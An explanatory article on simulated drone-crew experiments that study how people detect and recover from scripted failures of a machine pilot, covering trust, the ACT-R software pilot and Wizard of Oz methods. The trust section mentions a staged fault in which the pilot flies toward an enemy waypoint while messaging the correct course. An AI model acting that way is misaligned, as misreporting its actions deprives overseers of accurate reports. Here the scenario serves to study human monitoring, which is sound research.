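# Testing human-autonomy teams with simulated machine failures

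## Why make a machine teammate fail on purpose?

Human-autonomy teaming is the study of people and autonomous machines working as members of one team. Many of its experiments take place in simulators. Researchers give a small team a mission, make the machine or its equipment fail at a preset moment, and record how the people notice the fault, what they do about it, and whether they keep trusting the machine.

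One such failure comes from an experiment at Arizona State University. Two participants sit in one room with a partition between them. The navigator plans the route of a simulated drone, and the photographer works its camera. A pilot in another room flies the drone, and the participants believe the pilot is a computer program. Everyone communicates by typing. During the second mission, the pilot keeps asking for the details of the next target after the navigator has sent them. *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) calls this fault a comprehension error. The team has 420 seconds to overcome it. The two people have to keep sending accurate information until the pilot understands, and then get a good photograph.

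The pilot is a researcher following a script. Participants do not know that, but they have learned in training that the "program" has limited language abilities. A navigator who sees the same question for the third time can blame either a faulty pilot or a badly worded message. *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming* (Lematta, 2019) reproduces the guide that participants used in an earlier experiment on the same simulator. The researchers asked navigators to send a waypoint's name, type, radius and any speed or altitude limits in a single message, written in plain sentences, and warned that shorthand could confuse the pilot. A navigator who has just read that advice may well suspect their own wording first. Johnson and colleagues reasoned that a team in this position has to recognise the failure without giving up on the machine.

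### Teammates and tools

A human-autonomy team has at least one person and at least one autonomous machine agent. They share a goal and have distinct roles that depend on each other. Definitions vary slightly between papers. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019) emphasizes working interdependently over time, while *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes distinct roles and shared goals.

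Interdependence is the hardest requirement for a team to meet. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* gives the example of an infantry soldier, who may rely heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map, though none of them is a team member. Several people who each report separately to an officer and wait for separate orders are not a team either. The drone crew meets the requirement because the navigator knows the speed and altitude limits, the pilot controls speed and altitude, and the photographer knows what the camera needs, so nobody can get the picture alone.

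The experimenters distinguish automation from autonomy by how freely the machine can act. *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2019) describes automation as taking over a task only when a person directs it to, whereas an autonomous machine makes its own choices with no person in direct or supervisory control. People treat an autonomous machine more as a peer, rather than supervising it as they would automation. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a military pilot who sets a course on the autopilot without hesitation but would probably recoil if an autonomous drone replaced a trusted wingman on a dangerous mission. The pilot's life depends on a machine's decisions in both cases, but the autopilot's task is narrow and easy to verify, while the pilot has to believe that the drone will help when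 it matters.

The boundary is not sharp. Lyons and colleagues concede that machines are ultimately algorithms and that the distinction depends on who is judging. Bhatti, Demir and colleagues, in *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, treat it as a spectrum. The National Academies committee prefers to ask whom a system is autonomous from and what it is autonomous to do. By that test, a spacecraft that puts itself into safe mode has high autonomy for that one action, while a human who acts only on orders has little.

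The same distinction is used to classify failures in the drone experiments. An *autonomy failure* is a fault in the machine teammate's own understanding, decisions or actions, like the repeated question. An *automation failure* is a fault in equipment, such as a lost display or a cut message channel. The second label is loose, since a display doesn't perform a delegated task, but the two kinds of failure require different responses. When a display fails, a teammate who can still see the missing figures has to pass them on. If the machine pilot misunderstands information it has already been sent, the people have to get the pilot to understand it.

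Some researchers doubt that a machine should be called a teammate. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, whose argument the National Academies committee recounts, thinks the word leads users to expect more than designers can deliver and will leave them misled or disappointed. He prefers "supertools" or "active appliances", names that make it clear the human is in control. The committee agreed in 2022 that AI systems fell well short of good teammates. It kept the word to focus designers on what a teammate has to do, and because armed forces already work with birds and other animals. It also said that being on a team does not imply equal authority.

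Both sides want people in charge, so they disagree mostly about how the word "teammate" affects users' expectations. Users are divided too. Lyons and colleagues describe a study in which about a third of the workers questioned saw the "intelligent" technologies they worked with as teammates. The experiments can go ahead without settling this because they need only a machine whose job the others depend on, such as the pilot in the drone task. Shneiderman's worry still bears on the results, because a person who expects a capable colleague may be more disappointed when the pilot cannot process a simple message.

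### Imitating a workplace and imitating a machine

The drone station is a *synthetic task environment*, a laboratory simulation that keeps the mental and teamwork demands of a real job without copying all its equipment. Cooke, DeJoode and colleagues (2004), in *The Role of Individual and Team Cognition in Uninhabited Air Vehicle Command-and-Control*, contrast this with the usual simulator, which recreates the work environment and its machinery. Designers of a synthetic task instead identify the parts of the job that bear on their research question, reproduce those closely, and leave out the rest.

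The drone station simulates the work of a ground crew for the US Air Force's Predator. It keeps the division of knowledge among three roles, the negotiation over altitude and airspeed before each photograph, and the time pressure, but not the look and feel of the actual consoles. Participants use a mouse, two monitors and a chat window, and can learn the work in a little over an hour.

Cooke and colleagues see this approach as a middle ground between artificial laboratory tasks, which may have little to do with any job, and field studies, which researchers can't properly control. It is safe and cheap, and researchers can change the scenario or add a measurement more easily than in a simulator built to replicate equipment. They also admit that a badly designed simulation could be both poorly controlled and unrealistic.

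The standard complaint is that the set-up has low fidelity, meaning it does not closely resemble the real station, so its results may not apply there. Cooke and colleagues answer that fidelity has several dimensions. A study of why operators misread a particular instrument needs an accurate instrument, while a study of decisions under stress can use a plain screen as long as the decisions and stress are accurate. This is a good answer, but researchers still have to know which features of the real job matter to their question. For responses to failure, those may include features that are hard to reproduce in a laboratory, such as danger and long stretches in which nothing goes wrong.

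Researchers use "emulation", or a near synonym, for two different things in this work. The simulator emulates a workplace, and Bhatti and colleagues describe it as mimicking the cognitive tasks of a drone ground station. The hidden researcher emulates a machine agent, which is called the *Wizard of Oz method*. The distinction matters because either emulation can fail on its own. A realistic ground station might have an unconvincing computer pilot, or a convincing pilot might fly in a task that no real crew would recognise.

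### Faults on a schedule

An earlier drone experiment used real software as the pilot. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* reports that this software could not understand ambiguous or cryptic messages and sometimes malfunctioned when it received them, so the scripted comprehension error resembles a real failure. Waiting for such failures to happen on their own would make teams hard to compare, because the failures depend on what each team types. A careful team might see none and a careless one several, so any comparison would mix up how well the teams recovered with how many failures they had caused.

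Failures in working systems are even harder to study. Reliable machines rarely fail, so a researcher could watch for months and see very few failures. Those failures differ in cause, severity and circumstance, and the crews differ too. The records often lack the details researchers need, such as who first noticed something odd and what that person believed the machine was doing.

Researchers who inject a fault know its start, cause and remedy. They can therefore time how long someone takes to react and tell a machine's mistake from a person's. They also define recovery in advance, so they can score each team the same way. In the opening case, the team has recovered if the pilot has the right information and the team has a good photograph within 420 seconds. McNeese and colleagues let the mission continue even if the team failed to recover.

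Staging failures gives researchers many more of them to study. Johnson and colleagues ran 30 teams through five missions. The first had no failures and served as a baseline, and the other four had two each, so there were eight scheduled failures per team and 240 overall. Bhatti and colleagues point out that having a person play the pilot from a script let them introduce the same autonomy failures in every team, and Johnson and colleagues add that nobody would want these behaviours in a real agent. The human pilot can also imitate machines that do not exist yet, so nobody has to build and rebuild the software.

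Scheduled failures are well suited to comparing teams under the same conditions, but they are much weaker evidence about how quickly someone would notice the first failure in a year. With two failures in every 40-minute mission, participants have good reason to expect trouble by the third or fourth mission, unlike the operator of a dependable machine. Choosing the remedy in advance also limits the test to whether teams find the solution the researchers had in mind.

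### Trust, calibration and reliance

A machine's failure delays its team and may also change how the people on the team treat the machine afterwards. Most work on this starts from John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition of *trust* as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. People don't need to trust a machine if they can predict its every action or if its mistakes have no consequences for them. In the laboratory, participants are only mildly vulnerable, since they stand to lose a photograph and some points.

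*Reliance* is what a person lets the machine do. The National Academies' *Trusting AI Teammates* (2022) treats trust as only one influence on reliance, alongside self-confidence, workload and the demands of the task. An overworked navigator may trust the pilot very little and still not monitor it. Participants in the drone task cannot take over the controls, so they have to rely on the pilot to fly, and they can show any doubts only through what they check, repeat or ask.

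*Trust calibration* is the match between how far a person trusts a machine and how trustworthy the machine is. In the usual account, given by Johnson and colleagues, people who trust a machine too much lose track of what it is doing and are unprepared when it fails. Those who trust it too little take on extra work or stop using a machine that could have helped them.

Teams can do badly in the staged failures by trusting the pilot too much or too little. In one failure, the pilot flies towards an enemy waypoint while sending messages that describe the correct course, and a navigator who believes the messages will miss the error. In the comprehension error, a photographer who gives up on the pilot stops sending information just when persistence would have worked. No fixed level of trust works for both failures, which is a good reason to test teams on more than one kind of fault.

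But good calibration does not guarantee good performance. The National Academies committee cites conflicting results, and one explanation is that people and machines may find the same cases hard. Knowing when to doubt the machine then helps little, because the person would get those cases wrong too. People can even be right to rely on a machine that does a task worse than they would, if that frees them for something more important.

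Definitions of trust also differ between papers from the same simulator. Johnson and colleagues use Lee and See's definition. McNeese and colleagues define it as a person's confidence in another's words, actions and decisions, and a willingness to act on them. Bhatti and colleagues propose defining it as the expectation that teammates will share the information one needs. A pilot that flies well but volunteers no information could score high on one definition and low on another.

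The experimenters collect three main kinds of evidence. Performance measures record whether the team overcame each failure in time and how efficiently it photographed its targets. Communication measures record who sent typed messages to whom, when, and whether they were offering or requesting information. Participants also fill out questionnaires about their trust in each teammate and their workload. The results can conflict, as when a team recovers quickly from a failure but distrusts the pilot afterward. The chat log has a time for every message, but Johnson and colleagues gave their trust questionnaires only after the first and fifth missions, with all eight failures in between, so they could not attribute a drop in trust to any one failure.

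## How does the simulated drone ground station work?

The drone experiments all use the same simulator, the Remotely Piloted Aircraft System Synthetic Task Environment, or RPAS-STE. Nancy Cooke, now a professor of human systems engineering at Arizona State, started the laboratory with a defence equipment grant in 1997. She and Steven Shope, of the firm US Positioning, designed the simulator to study all-human crews, before the research on machine teammates began.

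The simulator's design started from an analysis of how ground crews at Indian Springs, Nevada, controlled the US Air Force's Predator drone. Other groups built simulators of the same job to test a single operator's skills. In their 2004 report, Cooke and colleagues explain that they concentrated on the parts of the job that take a team, such as planning, replanning and coordinating.

The early crews wore headsets and talked over a push-to-talk intercom. *Cognitive Coordination on the Network Centric Battlefield* (Cooke and Myers, 2009) describes the switch to typed chat. The laboratory was helping to develop a software pilot, which would not need to recognise speech if the crew typed, and military control rooms were also using more chat. In 2010 the Office of Naval Research paid for new hardware. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes the rebuilt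 station, which has eight consoles, four for team members and four for experimenters, with chat built in. The failure experiments use this version.

### Three roles and what each one lacks

Each crew member has different screens and different controls, and each lacks something that a teammate has.

| Role | Sees | Controls | Has to get from teammates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator | Map, details of each waypoint, the drone's speed and altitude | The route | Whether the photograph was good |
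| Pilot | Flight instruments and the current route | Speed, altitude and heading | The limits at the next waypoint, the speed and altitude the camera needs, and whether the photograph was good |
| Photographer | Camera settings, examples of good photographs, the drone's speed and altitude | The camera | How close the drone must be to the target, and any change in speed or altitude |

The three members' screens overlap a little, so all of them can normally see the drone's speed and altitude. Without that overlap, a team could only wait for a lost display to come back.

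Crew members also have to know what information each of them needs. When crews talked over headsets, Cooke and colleagues tested this knowledge with a list of 16 messages, such as the navigator telling the pilot the flight restrictions or the pilot telling the photographer the altitude. Participants imagined that a new priority target had just arrived and ticked the messages they thought were absolutely necessary to photograph it. The researchers' answer key classed each message as always, possibly or never necessary.

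Teaching people about each other's jobs doesn't remove the need for messages. In an early experiment, the researchers encouraged ten teams to share what they knew, and kept eight others from discussing the task or looking at each other's displays. The sharing teams learned more about the task as a whole but performed no better. Eighteen teams are too few to rule out a small benefit, but the result makes sense because a pilot may know that cameras need a suitable altitude and still not know which altitude the photographer wants for a particular target.

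### One target from start to finish

The procedure in this example is real, but the waypoint names and all the settings are invented.

The navigator's map shows a restricted operating zone, an area that the drone may enter and leave only at fixed points. The drone enters at a waypoint called BRK and leaves at another called HLW. Two targets, MILL and DOCK, lie between them. The team loses points if the drone flies too close to a nearby hazard waypoint. The navigator plans a route around the hazard and tells the pilot that BRK comes next, that it is an entry point, and that the drone must cross it at 150 to 200 knots. The simulator registers the arrival only if the drone keeps to the limits.

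While the drone is on its way to BRK, the navigator types the details of the first target, MILL. It has an altitude limit of 2,000 to 3,000 feet, a speed limit of 200 to 250 knots and an effective radius of five miles. The effective radius defines the area around a waypoint where the limits apply and the camera works.

The photographer now checks that the camera's zoom suits the drone's altitude and that its shutter speed suits the drone's speed. The drone is at 2,200 feet, which is too low for this photograph, so the photographer asks the pilot for 2,700. The pilot must have heard the navigator's limits to judge this request. Because 2,700 feet is within them, the pilot can agree. If the photographer had asked for 3,400, the pilot would have had to refuse, and the two would have had to settle on a lower altitude.

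The drone comes within five miles of MILL and the photographer takes a picture, but it is blurred. The photographer corrects the shutter speed, tries again, compares the result with the example on file and tells the others that the photograph is good. The pilot can now head for DOCK, where the crew repeats these steps. Then the drone leaves through HLW and flies to the next zone.

The researchers call this sequence *information, negotiation, feedback*. The navigator informs the pilot, the pilot and photographer negotiate, and the photographer reports the outcome. Johnson and colleagues consider all three steps essential for every target, and note that a team that finishes them quickly can start on the next target sooner. The steps have a fixed order but flexible timing, so a navigator can send the limits several minutes ahead or wait for the pilot to ask.

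Real crews communicate less neatly than in the example. Slides that Nancy Cooke presented in 2019 include an excerpt from the chat log of a crew working with the software pilot. The navigator sent a target's altitude limits at 804 seconds and its speed limits at 925 seconds. Between those messages, the pilot had already asked which waypoint came after that target.

### Forty minutes and about a dozen targets

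A mission lasts up to 40 minutes but can end sooner if the crew has photographed every target. Most missions have 11 to 13 targets spread over five restricted zones. High-workload missions have up to 20 targets in seven zones. To photograph them all, a crew has a little over three minutes per target in an ordinary mission and two minutes in the busiest.

Chat uses up some of that time. Cooke and colleagues reported in 2016 that, in the laboratory's first experiment with typed messages, an average of 10.5 seconds passed between one person sending a message and another opening it. If a target took only three messages, each waiting on the one before, the crew would lose about half a minute, not counting time spent typing or thinking. That is a quarter of the time available for each target in a 20-target mission. Crews can avoid much of this delay by sending information before anyone needs it,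 so the researchers pay close attention to who volunteers information and who has to ask.

Crews take several missions to get good at the task. In the early all-human experiments, the researchers checked that each person could do their own job before the first mission, yet team scores kept rising until about the fourth. Cooke and colleagues concluded that the members were learning to get information to the right person at the right time. This makes the failure experiments harder to interpret, because they introduce their first faults in the second mission, when crews may still be improving. A crew that copes better with a fault in the fourth mission may have learned something about faults or may just have improved at the task overall.

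### The rooms and the consoles

The laboratory already kept the pilot in a separate room when all three crew members were ordinary participants. In the experiment that introduced chat, the pilot entered on the opposite side of the building and did not meet the others until the debriefing. So the layout needed little change when a computer program, or a researcher pretending to be one, took over as pilot.

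In that version of the chat system, which Cooke and Myers describe, a button lit up when a message arrived. Participants held down a key to read the message, and when they released the key, the message moved into a list of old messages. To reply, they typed a message, chose one or more recipients and pressed another key to send it. This is clumsier than ordinary chat, but because people had to press a key to read each message, the log could record when they opened it as well as when the sender sent it.

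Two experimenters ran the missions from an adjoining room. They could view any participant's screen, watch through cameras behind each seat, log steps in the crew's coordination in real time, and start a communication glitch. From the rebuilt consoles, experimenters can also stage equipment faults by cutting a chosen message channel or taking control of the software on a participant's screen.

The same people run the mission and judge the crew, which could bias their ratings but not the automatic logs. In one of the chat experiments, an experimenter rated the crew's communication from 1 to 5 after each target. Experimenters who know that a fault has just begun may be more forgiving or look harder for signs of trouble.

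### What the researchers can and cannot observe

According to Cooke's 2019 slides, the simulator keeps three kinds of record on a shared clock: the state of the vehicle, such as its altitude and fuel; the use of the controls, such as setting the zoom or sending a route plan; and the messages between team members. Each of the three members can write to either teammate or to both, so there are nine possible combinations of sender and recipient.

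When a crew misses a photograph, researchers can use these records to check whether the navigator sent the altitude limits, when the pilot received them, whether the photographer asked for a change and whether the drone then climbed. The crew has no other way to coordinate during a mission, so the log contains nearly everything the members tell each other.

The software records each message's sender, recipient and time, but not its purpose. A person has to read the text and decide whether the sender was offering information, asking for it or doing something else. The time at which somebody opened a message also doesn't show that they understood it, which matters when the fault under study is a misunderstanding.

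Typed chat also removes vocal cues such as hesitation and a tone of alarm. The experiment that introduced chat compared ten teams that typed with ten that talked. The teams that talked scored higher in each of the first four missions, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few teams, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Cooke and Myers found, however, that photographers performed significantly better when they could talk.

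Chat can also hide failures, which is a more awkward side effect for anyone studying them. In a later experiment, the researchers cut the messages between particular members of all-human crews, expecting the crews to notice and work around the break. Cooke and colleagues report that the crews largely failed to notice, and they blame the delays that are normal in chat. When a colleague on a headset doesn't answer a question, the silence seems odd within seconds, but in a chat window it could just mean that the colleague is busy. A crew that reacts slowly to a dead channel may therefore be responding sensibly to what it can see.

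The loss of gesture probably matters less, because real drone operators usually talk over headsets with their eyes on their screens, even when they sit in the same room, as Cooke and colleagues noted in 2004.

The ban on taking the controls from the pilot matters more. It produces plenty of messages to study, but it also rules out an obvious response to a faulty pilot, which is to switch it off and fly the drone by hand. The experiments can measure how well people use messages to get a failing pilot back on task, but not how soon they would have given up and taken over.

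## Who or what plays the machine teammate?

The pilot, which the crew cannot switch off, is sometimes a machine and sometimes a person pretending to be one. This choice affects what an experiment can show. A hidden person can fail on schedule, which a real program cannot do, but may not act much like a machine. The Arizona laboratory has tried both, and first asked how much it matters what the crew believes about the pilot.

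### Telling people that the pilot is a computer

While the software pilot was still in development, Cooke and colleagues ran the all-human experiment in which crews largely failed to notice cut message channels. The experiment also tested the effect of believing that the pilot was a computer. Twenty crews of three participants flew five missions each. In ten crews, the researchers told the navigator and the photographer that the pilot was a person at another site. In the other ten, they said that the pilot was a computer. All 20 pilots were participants, assigned to the role at random, so any consistent difference between the groups should come from what the other two members believed.

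Whether crews believed their teammate was a computer or a human made almost no difference to the mission score, which starts at 1,000 and falls with alarms, missed targets and a slow rate of good photographs. The crews also sent similar numbers of messages, roughly 109 per mission with a supposed computer and 102 with a supposed human.

The content of their messages seems to have changed more. Crews with a supposed computer made 696 suggestions to one another over the experiment, compared with 511 in the other group, and nearly all of them came from the navigator or the photographer. Cooke and colleagues concluded that people felt they needed to control the automation. The evidence for this is weak, because the average difference between the groups was far from statistically significant, and the variation in the gap from mission to mission was significant only at the 10 per cent level, not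 the usual 5.

In later analyses, the laboratory found that crews with a supposed computer teammate also planned ahead less and had lower *target processing efficiency*. This score starts at 1,000 for each target and loses one point for every second the drone spends within the target's radius and 200 points for a missed photograph. A crew can spend a long time at its targets and still earn an ordinary mission score, so the two results are consistent. Perhaps people who think they are dealing with a program give it one instruction at a time and don't discuss what comes next, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

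Participants nevertheless liked the supposed computer. Compared with participants who had a supposedly human pilot, they agreed more strongly that the pilot was a good team member, were keener to work with the same pilot again, and reported less workload by the last mission. These results are surprising because *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate* (Cooke and Myers, 2013) had reported preliminary observations from the same experiment of crews ignoring the "synthetic agent" and writing to it tersely. Attitudes may have improved with time, since encouraging and helpful messages were more common with the supposed human in the first two missions and with the supposed computer in the last two. Low expectations may also have helped, since the pilot was really an ordinary student, and a computer that could chat and fly like one would have been impressive at the time.

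### A pilot made of software

The Air Force Research Laboratory built the real synthetic teammate, a drone pilot, with ACT-R, a long-running computer model of human thinking. ACT-R has separate modules for seeing, moving, remembering and tracking goals, and a central system of if-then rules coordinates them. The pilot had about 2,400 of these rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. One part of the program interpreted messages, another composed them, and a third flew the drone. A fourth tracked the situation to give the other three context. The Air Force team chose ACT-R partly because its staff knew it well, and partly because it accurately predicts human performance on small mental steps such as retrieving a memory.

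Language caused the most trouble, which is why participants received the guide asking for complete messages in plain sentences. Even clear messages could be misinterpreted if they arrived in an awkward order. For example, the navigator might say that the next waypoint is an exit, the photographer might then ask for more than 3,000 feet for the current target, and the navigator might add that there are no restrictions. A human pilot would probably realise that the altitude request has nothing to do with the exit. The program might apply the request to the exit, and then also have trouble interpreting the message that there are no restrictions. Typing errors could also cause problems. According to the guide, the program would probably not recognise "haere" as the waypoint H-area, because the misspelling is so close to "here".

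In 120 test runs with simple partner programs, the program averaged 889 out of 1,000 on the pilot's individual score, which is better than human novices usually do. With human teammates, its average fell to 608, presumably because people's messages were less tidy and less well timed than the partner programs' messages.

Cooke and colleagues then compared three kinds of pilot in 30 crews, with ten crews for each kind. In one group, the pilot was the software. In another, it was a novice, who was a participant like the other two crew members. In the third, it was an experimenter who knew the task thoroughly and followed a script for offering and requesting information at the right moments. Each crew flew five missions.

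| Average result | Software pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's individual score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Target processing efficiency | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Experimenters' rating of teamwork, from 1 to 5 | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |

Crews with the expert did best on every measure. The software crews had a higher mission score than the novice crews, but the difference was not statistically significant. Cooke and colleagues describe the two groups as performing equally well, though with ten crews in each they could have missed a moderate difference in either direction. The software crews did significantly worse than the novice crews on target processing efficiency. The teamwork ratings deserve less weight than the automatic scores because the two experimenters who gave them agreed only fairly well.

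The researchers also set obstacles, such as a new target that appeared mid-mission. A crew's odds of overcoming an obstacle were about four times as high with the expert as with a novice, and about seven times as high as with the software. Software crews overcame somewhat fewer obstacles than novice crews, but again the difference was not significant. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because a crew triggered an obstacle by reaching a certain point in the mission, and the expert crews reached more of those points.

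The expert crews' mission scores rose from the first mission to the fourth and the novice crews' scores stayed about the same, but the software crews scored lower in their fifth mission than in their first. Software breakdowns may partly explain the drop. In four of the software crews' 50 missions, the program stopped interacting with its teammates even when they sent well-formed messages on time. The researchers replaced those four scores with statistical estimates.

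### How one pilot changes a whole crew

The other two members of each three-member crew behaved differently depending on who or what was the pilot. Crews with the expert pilot exchanged about 26 status updates per mission, crews with a novice about 19, and crews with the software about 15. The software crews also had to repeat their requests most often.

The researchers explain this by *entrainment*, in which the rest of the team adopts one member's timing and style of communication. The software could identify the information it needed for its own job but had little ability to work out what its teammates needed or when. It rarely sent information unprompted, and according to this explanation, its human teammates stopped doing so too. The expert offered and requested information early, and the others picked up the habit. Johnson and colleagues attribute the software's bad influence to its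 limited ability to communicate and coordinate, not to its being artificial. The belief experiment mostly supports them, since believing that the pilot was a computer did not change mission scores, although it was associated with lower efficiency at the targets.

Some of the counts support this account less well. Cooke and colleagues emphasize that crew members in the other two groups asked fewer questions about one another's status as the missions went on, while those in the software crews did not. But the software crews asked only about 5.5 such questions in their first mission, against 14.2 in the novice crews, so they had much less room to reduce the number.

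Another, simpler explanation for the expert's success is that a pilot who asks for the altitude limits in time will get them in time, whether or not anybody picks up a habit. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to remove the good example and see whether the crew keeps up the pattern, which is roughly what the later 30-team training experiment did.

*Exploring Dynamic Influences on Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2024) describes a study of trust in the same software, with 21 crews recruited at and around the Georgia Institute of Technology. For the first three missions, the pilot was either the ACT-R program or a trained experimenter. The experimenter was the pilot for every crew's fourth mission. The researchers compared trust questionnaires from before training with those from after the third mission to see whether trust followed the *entropy* of events in the simulator,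 a measure of how varied and unpredictable those events are. They calculated entropy for ten kinds of event, including alarms, turns and each crew member's use of the controls.

The study leaves open whether people trust a software pilot less than a human one. In the researchers' first statistical model, which accounted for about 91 per cent of the variation in trust, crews with the software trusted their pilot less. However, the model used 11 predictors for only 20 crews, after the researchers had removed one crew with an outsized influence on the result, and a model with so many predictors for so few crews can fit almost any data. Several predictors, including the type of pilot, also overlapped too heavily for the model to separate their effects reliably. When the researchers condensed the event measures and the type of pilot into three combined predictors, the model accounted for only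 25 per cent of the variation and was no longer significant as a whole. One of the three still had a significant link with trust, but it combined the type of pilot with alarms, turns and switches between resources.

### Turning a person into a machine

In the experiments on failure, the laboratory went back to a human pilot, a trained experimenter who imitates the ACT-R program, including its limitations. This is called the Wizard of Oz method, after the man behind the curtain in the children's story, and the hidden experimenter is called the wizard. The expert pilot in the ACT-R experiment also followed a script, but that script was meant to bring out the best in a crew, while the wizard's has to reproduce a mediocre machine.

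The script covers what the pilot writes and when, and how the pilot decides where to fly. If the navigator has not yet sent the altitude limits for the next target, a helpful human pilot might ask at once or guess. Under the standard script in the 30-team training experiment, the wizard had to wait 60 seconds before sending or requesting such essential information.

A wizard's delays may matter less than the order of the messages. *The Impact of Communication Timing and Sequencing on Team Performance* (2024) compared human-AI crews with all-human crews on the drone task. The timing of messages could differ between the two kinds of crew, but it was the sequence that predicted performance. So a wizard who sends a message five seconds late probably does less harm than one who asks about the photograph before asking for the altitude.

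A machine's understanding is harder to script than its timing. People can't help understanding "haere", so a wizard who imitates the software has to act as if the message made no sense, and do the same for every crew that makes a similar mistake. The script therefore has to specify which messages the machine accepts. Horizon's *The Wizard of Oz (WOz) experiment* describes how one group handled this with a pretend voice-controlled robot. An outline script set out the kinds of request the robot would respond to positively, and a shared document helped the wizard and the researcher track each other's actions.

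Besides producing faults on schedule, a wizard lets researchers quickly change how the simulated machine behaves. For one training condition, Johnson and colleagues made the pilot share information promptly during the practice mission by cutting the 60-second delay to 20 seconds and asking the wizard to speak up earlier. To try a different kind of machine, they had the wizard respond late during practice while a researcher suggested that the agent might be malfunctioning.

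### What can go wrong with a hidden human

Wizard of Oz experiments depend on deceiving the participants. Johnson and colleagues had approval from an ethics board and debriefed everyone after the last mission, and the participants risked only a poor score. The researchers can also argue that they have little choice, because nobody reacts naturally to a malfunction they know is staged. That defence seems fair for a game about photographs, but it would be weaker if the machine gave people advice about their health or money. The laboratory also recruits from one university and its surroundings, so a participant who tells a friend about the deception may spoil a later session.

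Participants may also realize that the machine is a person. After the belief experiment, the researchers asked the navigators and photographers who had supposedly worked with a computer whether they had ever suspected that the pilot was a human participant, and 90 per cent said yes. Cooke and colleagues say that the question was leading, that they can't tell how many people were guessing, and that the cover story had measurable effects anyway. These points are reasonable. Disbelief would have made the two groups more alike, so it may have hidden part of the effect.

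The wizards in the failure experiments should be more convincing, because the pilots in the belief experiment were untrained participants with no machine-like script. Still, 90 per cent is too high for that difference to explain entirely. Suspicion could do more damage once the faults begin, because a navigator who thinks a person is typing may take a question asked for the third time as a test or a joke instead of a malfunction.

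Wizards can drift from the script. They get tired, they improve with practice, and they may feel sorry for a crew that is struggling. If a wizard answers friendly crews a little faster, those crews have an easier machine to work with. Training helps, and researchers can check the simulator's log to see whether the wizard waited 60 seconds. The script can also change. Horizon's group progressively updated theirs during its studies, which is sensible for researchers who are still finding out what people will ask of a robot. In an experiment that compares groups of crews, updating the script would give later crews a different machine from earlier ones.

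Real software won't go easy on participants out of pity, as a human wizard might, and other laboratories can run the same program. The developers of the ACT-R pilot have released it under an open-source licence through SourceForge's *Synthetic Teammate* page. Laboratories can easily share a wizard's script too, but not the person who performs it.

Johnson and colleagues acknowledge another limitation: unlike some real agents, theirs did not learn over time. This was partly an advantage for their purposes, because if the pilot stays the same through all five missions and the crew gets better at handling it, the improvement must have come from the people. But such an experiment cannot show what happens when a crew and its machine adapt to each other, or when people keep working around a weakness the machine no longer has. A script could make the pilot improve on a schedule, but that would only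 imitate learning.

### Language models in the pilot's seat

Large language models easily handle the misspellings and shorthand that the ACT-R pilot could not, so they might be able to replace the human wizard. *On LLM Wizards* (2024) examines whether a language model can play this role, using persuasive conversations as its test case. A model could be used in very large studies, for which human wizards are too expensive. The paper does not recommend replacing people in every such experiment, and it sets out a procedure for estimating a model's risks and failures before any participant interacts with it.

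Several recent projects have used language models for work similar to the drone task. Ludwig, Tuohy and Finnigan (2026), in *Collaborative LLM-Based Agents for Autonomous Multi-UAV Mission Execution*, built a prototype that turns an operator's plain-language commands into structured instructions for the autopilots of several drones. The operator supervises the system, so it is more like a very capable tool than a third crew member with its own job. Lovaco (2025), in *The Large Language Model Pilot*, aimed to have a language model fly a simulated firefighting drone without a human crew and to study how well it kept to the mission's objectives. *Leveraging Generative AI to Create Lightweight Simulations for Far-Future Autonomous Teammates* (2025) concerns quick simulations of machines that do not exist yet, a job wizards do now. In *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025), language models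 stand in for the team members themselves. Researchers could use such a simulation to rehearse an experiment cheaply, but they would still need human participants to learn how people respond to a failing machine.

None of these projects puts a language model in a crew with two people and then makes it fail at scheduled times. Some evidence also suggests that a model which works well with one kind of partner may do badly with another. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) simulates a two-player task, with ten attempts for each pairing and a limit of 15 steps. Two planners based on language models succeeded in 60 per cent of their attempts. Two players trained by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, succeeded every time and needed only five steps on average. A language-model planner paired with a player trained by reinforcement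 learning failed all ten attempts. The sample is small, but the result resembles that of the ACT-R pilot, which excelled with partner programs but struggled with people.

Using a language model as the drone crew's pilot would remove the main deception, because the pilot would really be a computer, as participants are told. The researchers would still have to conceal that the faults were planned. Like the human wizard, the model would have to respond as if it could not understand a clear message, at the same point in the mission and for the same length of time in every crew. Someone would have to check the logs to confirm that it did.

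## How is a failure designed and timed?

Researchers staging a fault must decide what breaks, what the crew can see, how long the crew has and what counts as a recovery. The table lists these choices for the eight faults in the 30-team training experiment, as Johnson and colleagues describe them. It also includes the anticipation error, which occurred on its own only in an earlier study of 22 teams.

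| Failure | What breaks | What the crew sees | Limit in seconds | What the crew has to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographer data failure | The photographer's flight information | Waypoints, time, distance, bearing and course deviation vanish from the photographer's screen | 420 | Send the photographer the figures from another screen |
| Pilot data failure | The pilot's flight information | The pilot asks for the drone's current status | 420 | Send the pilot the figures from another screen |
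| One-way message cut | Messages from photographer to pilot | The photographer gets an error message at every attempt | 420 | Send the messages through the navigator |
| Display power failure | All six task screens, one after another | Screens go dark in turn, then come back | 330 | Realise that everyone will be affected and agree the settings early |
| Comprehension error I | The pilot's understanding of a message | The pilot keeps asking for information the crew has sent | 420 | Keep sending accurate information until the pilot understands |
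| Comprehension error II | The pilot's use of a message | The drone flies at the wrong speed and altitude for the target | 420 | Keep sending accurate information until the pilot understands |
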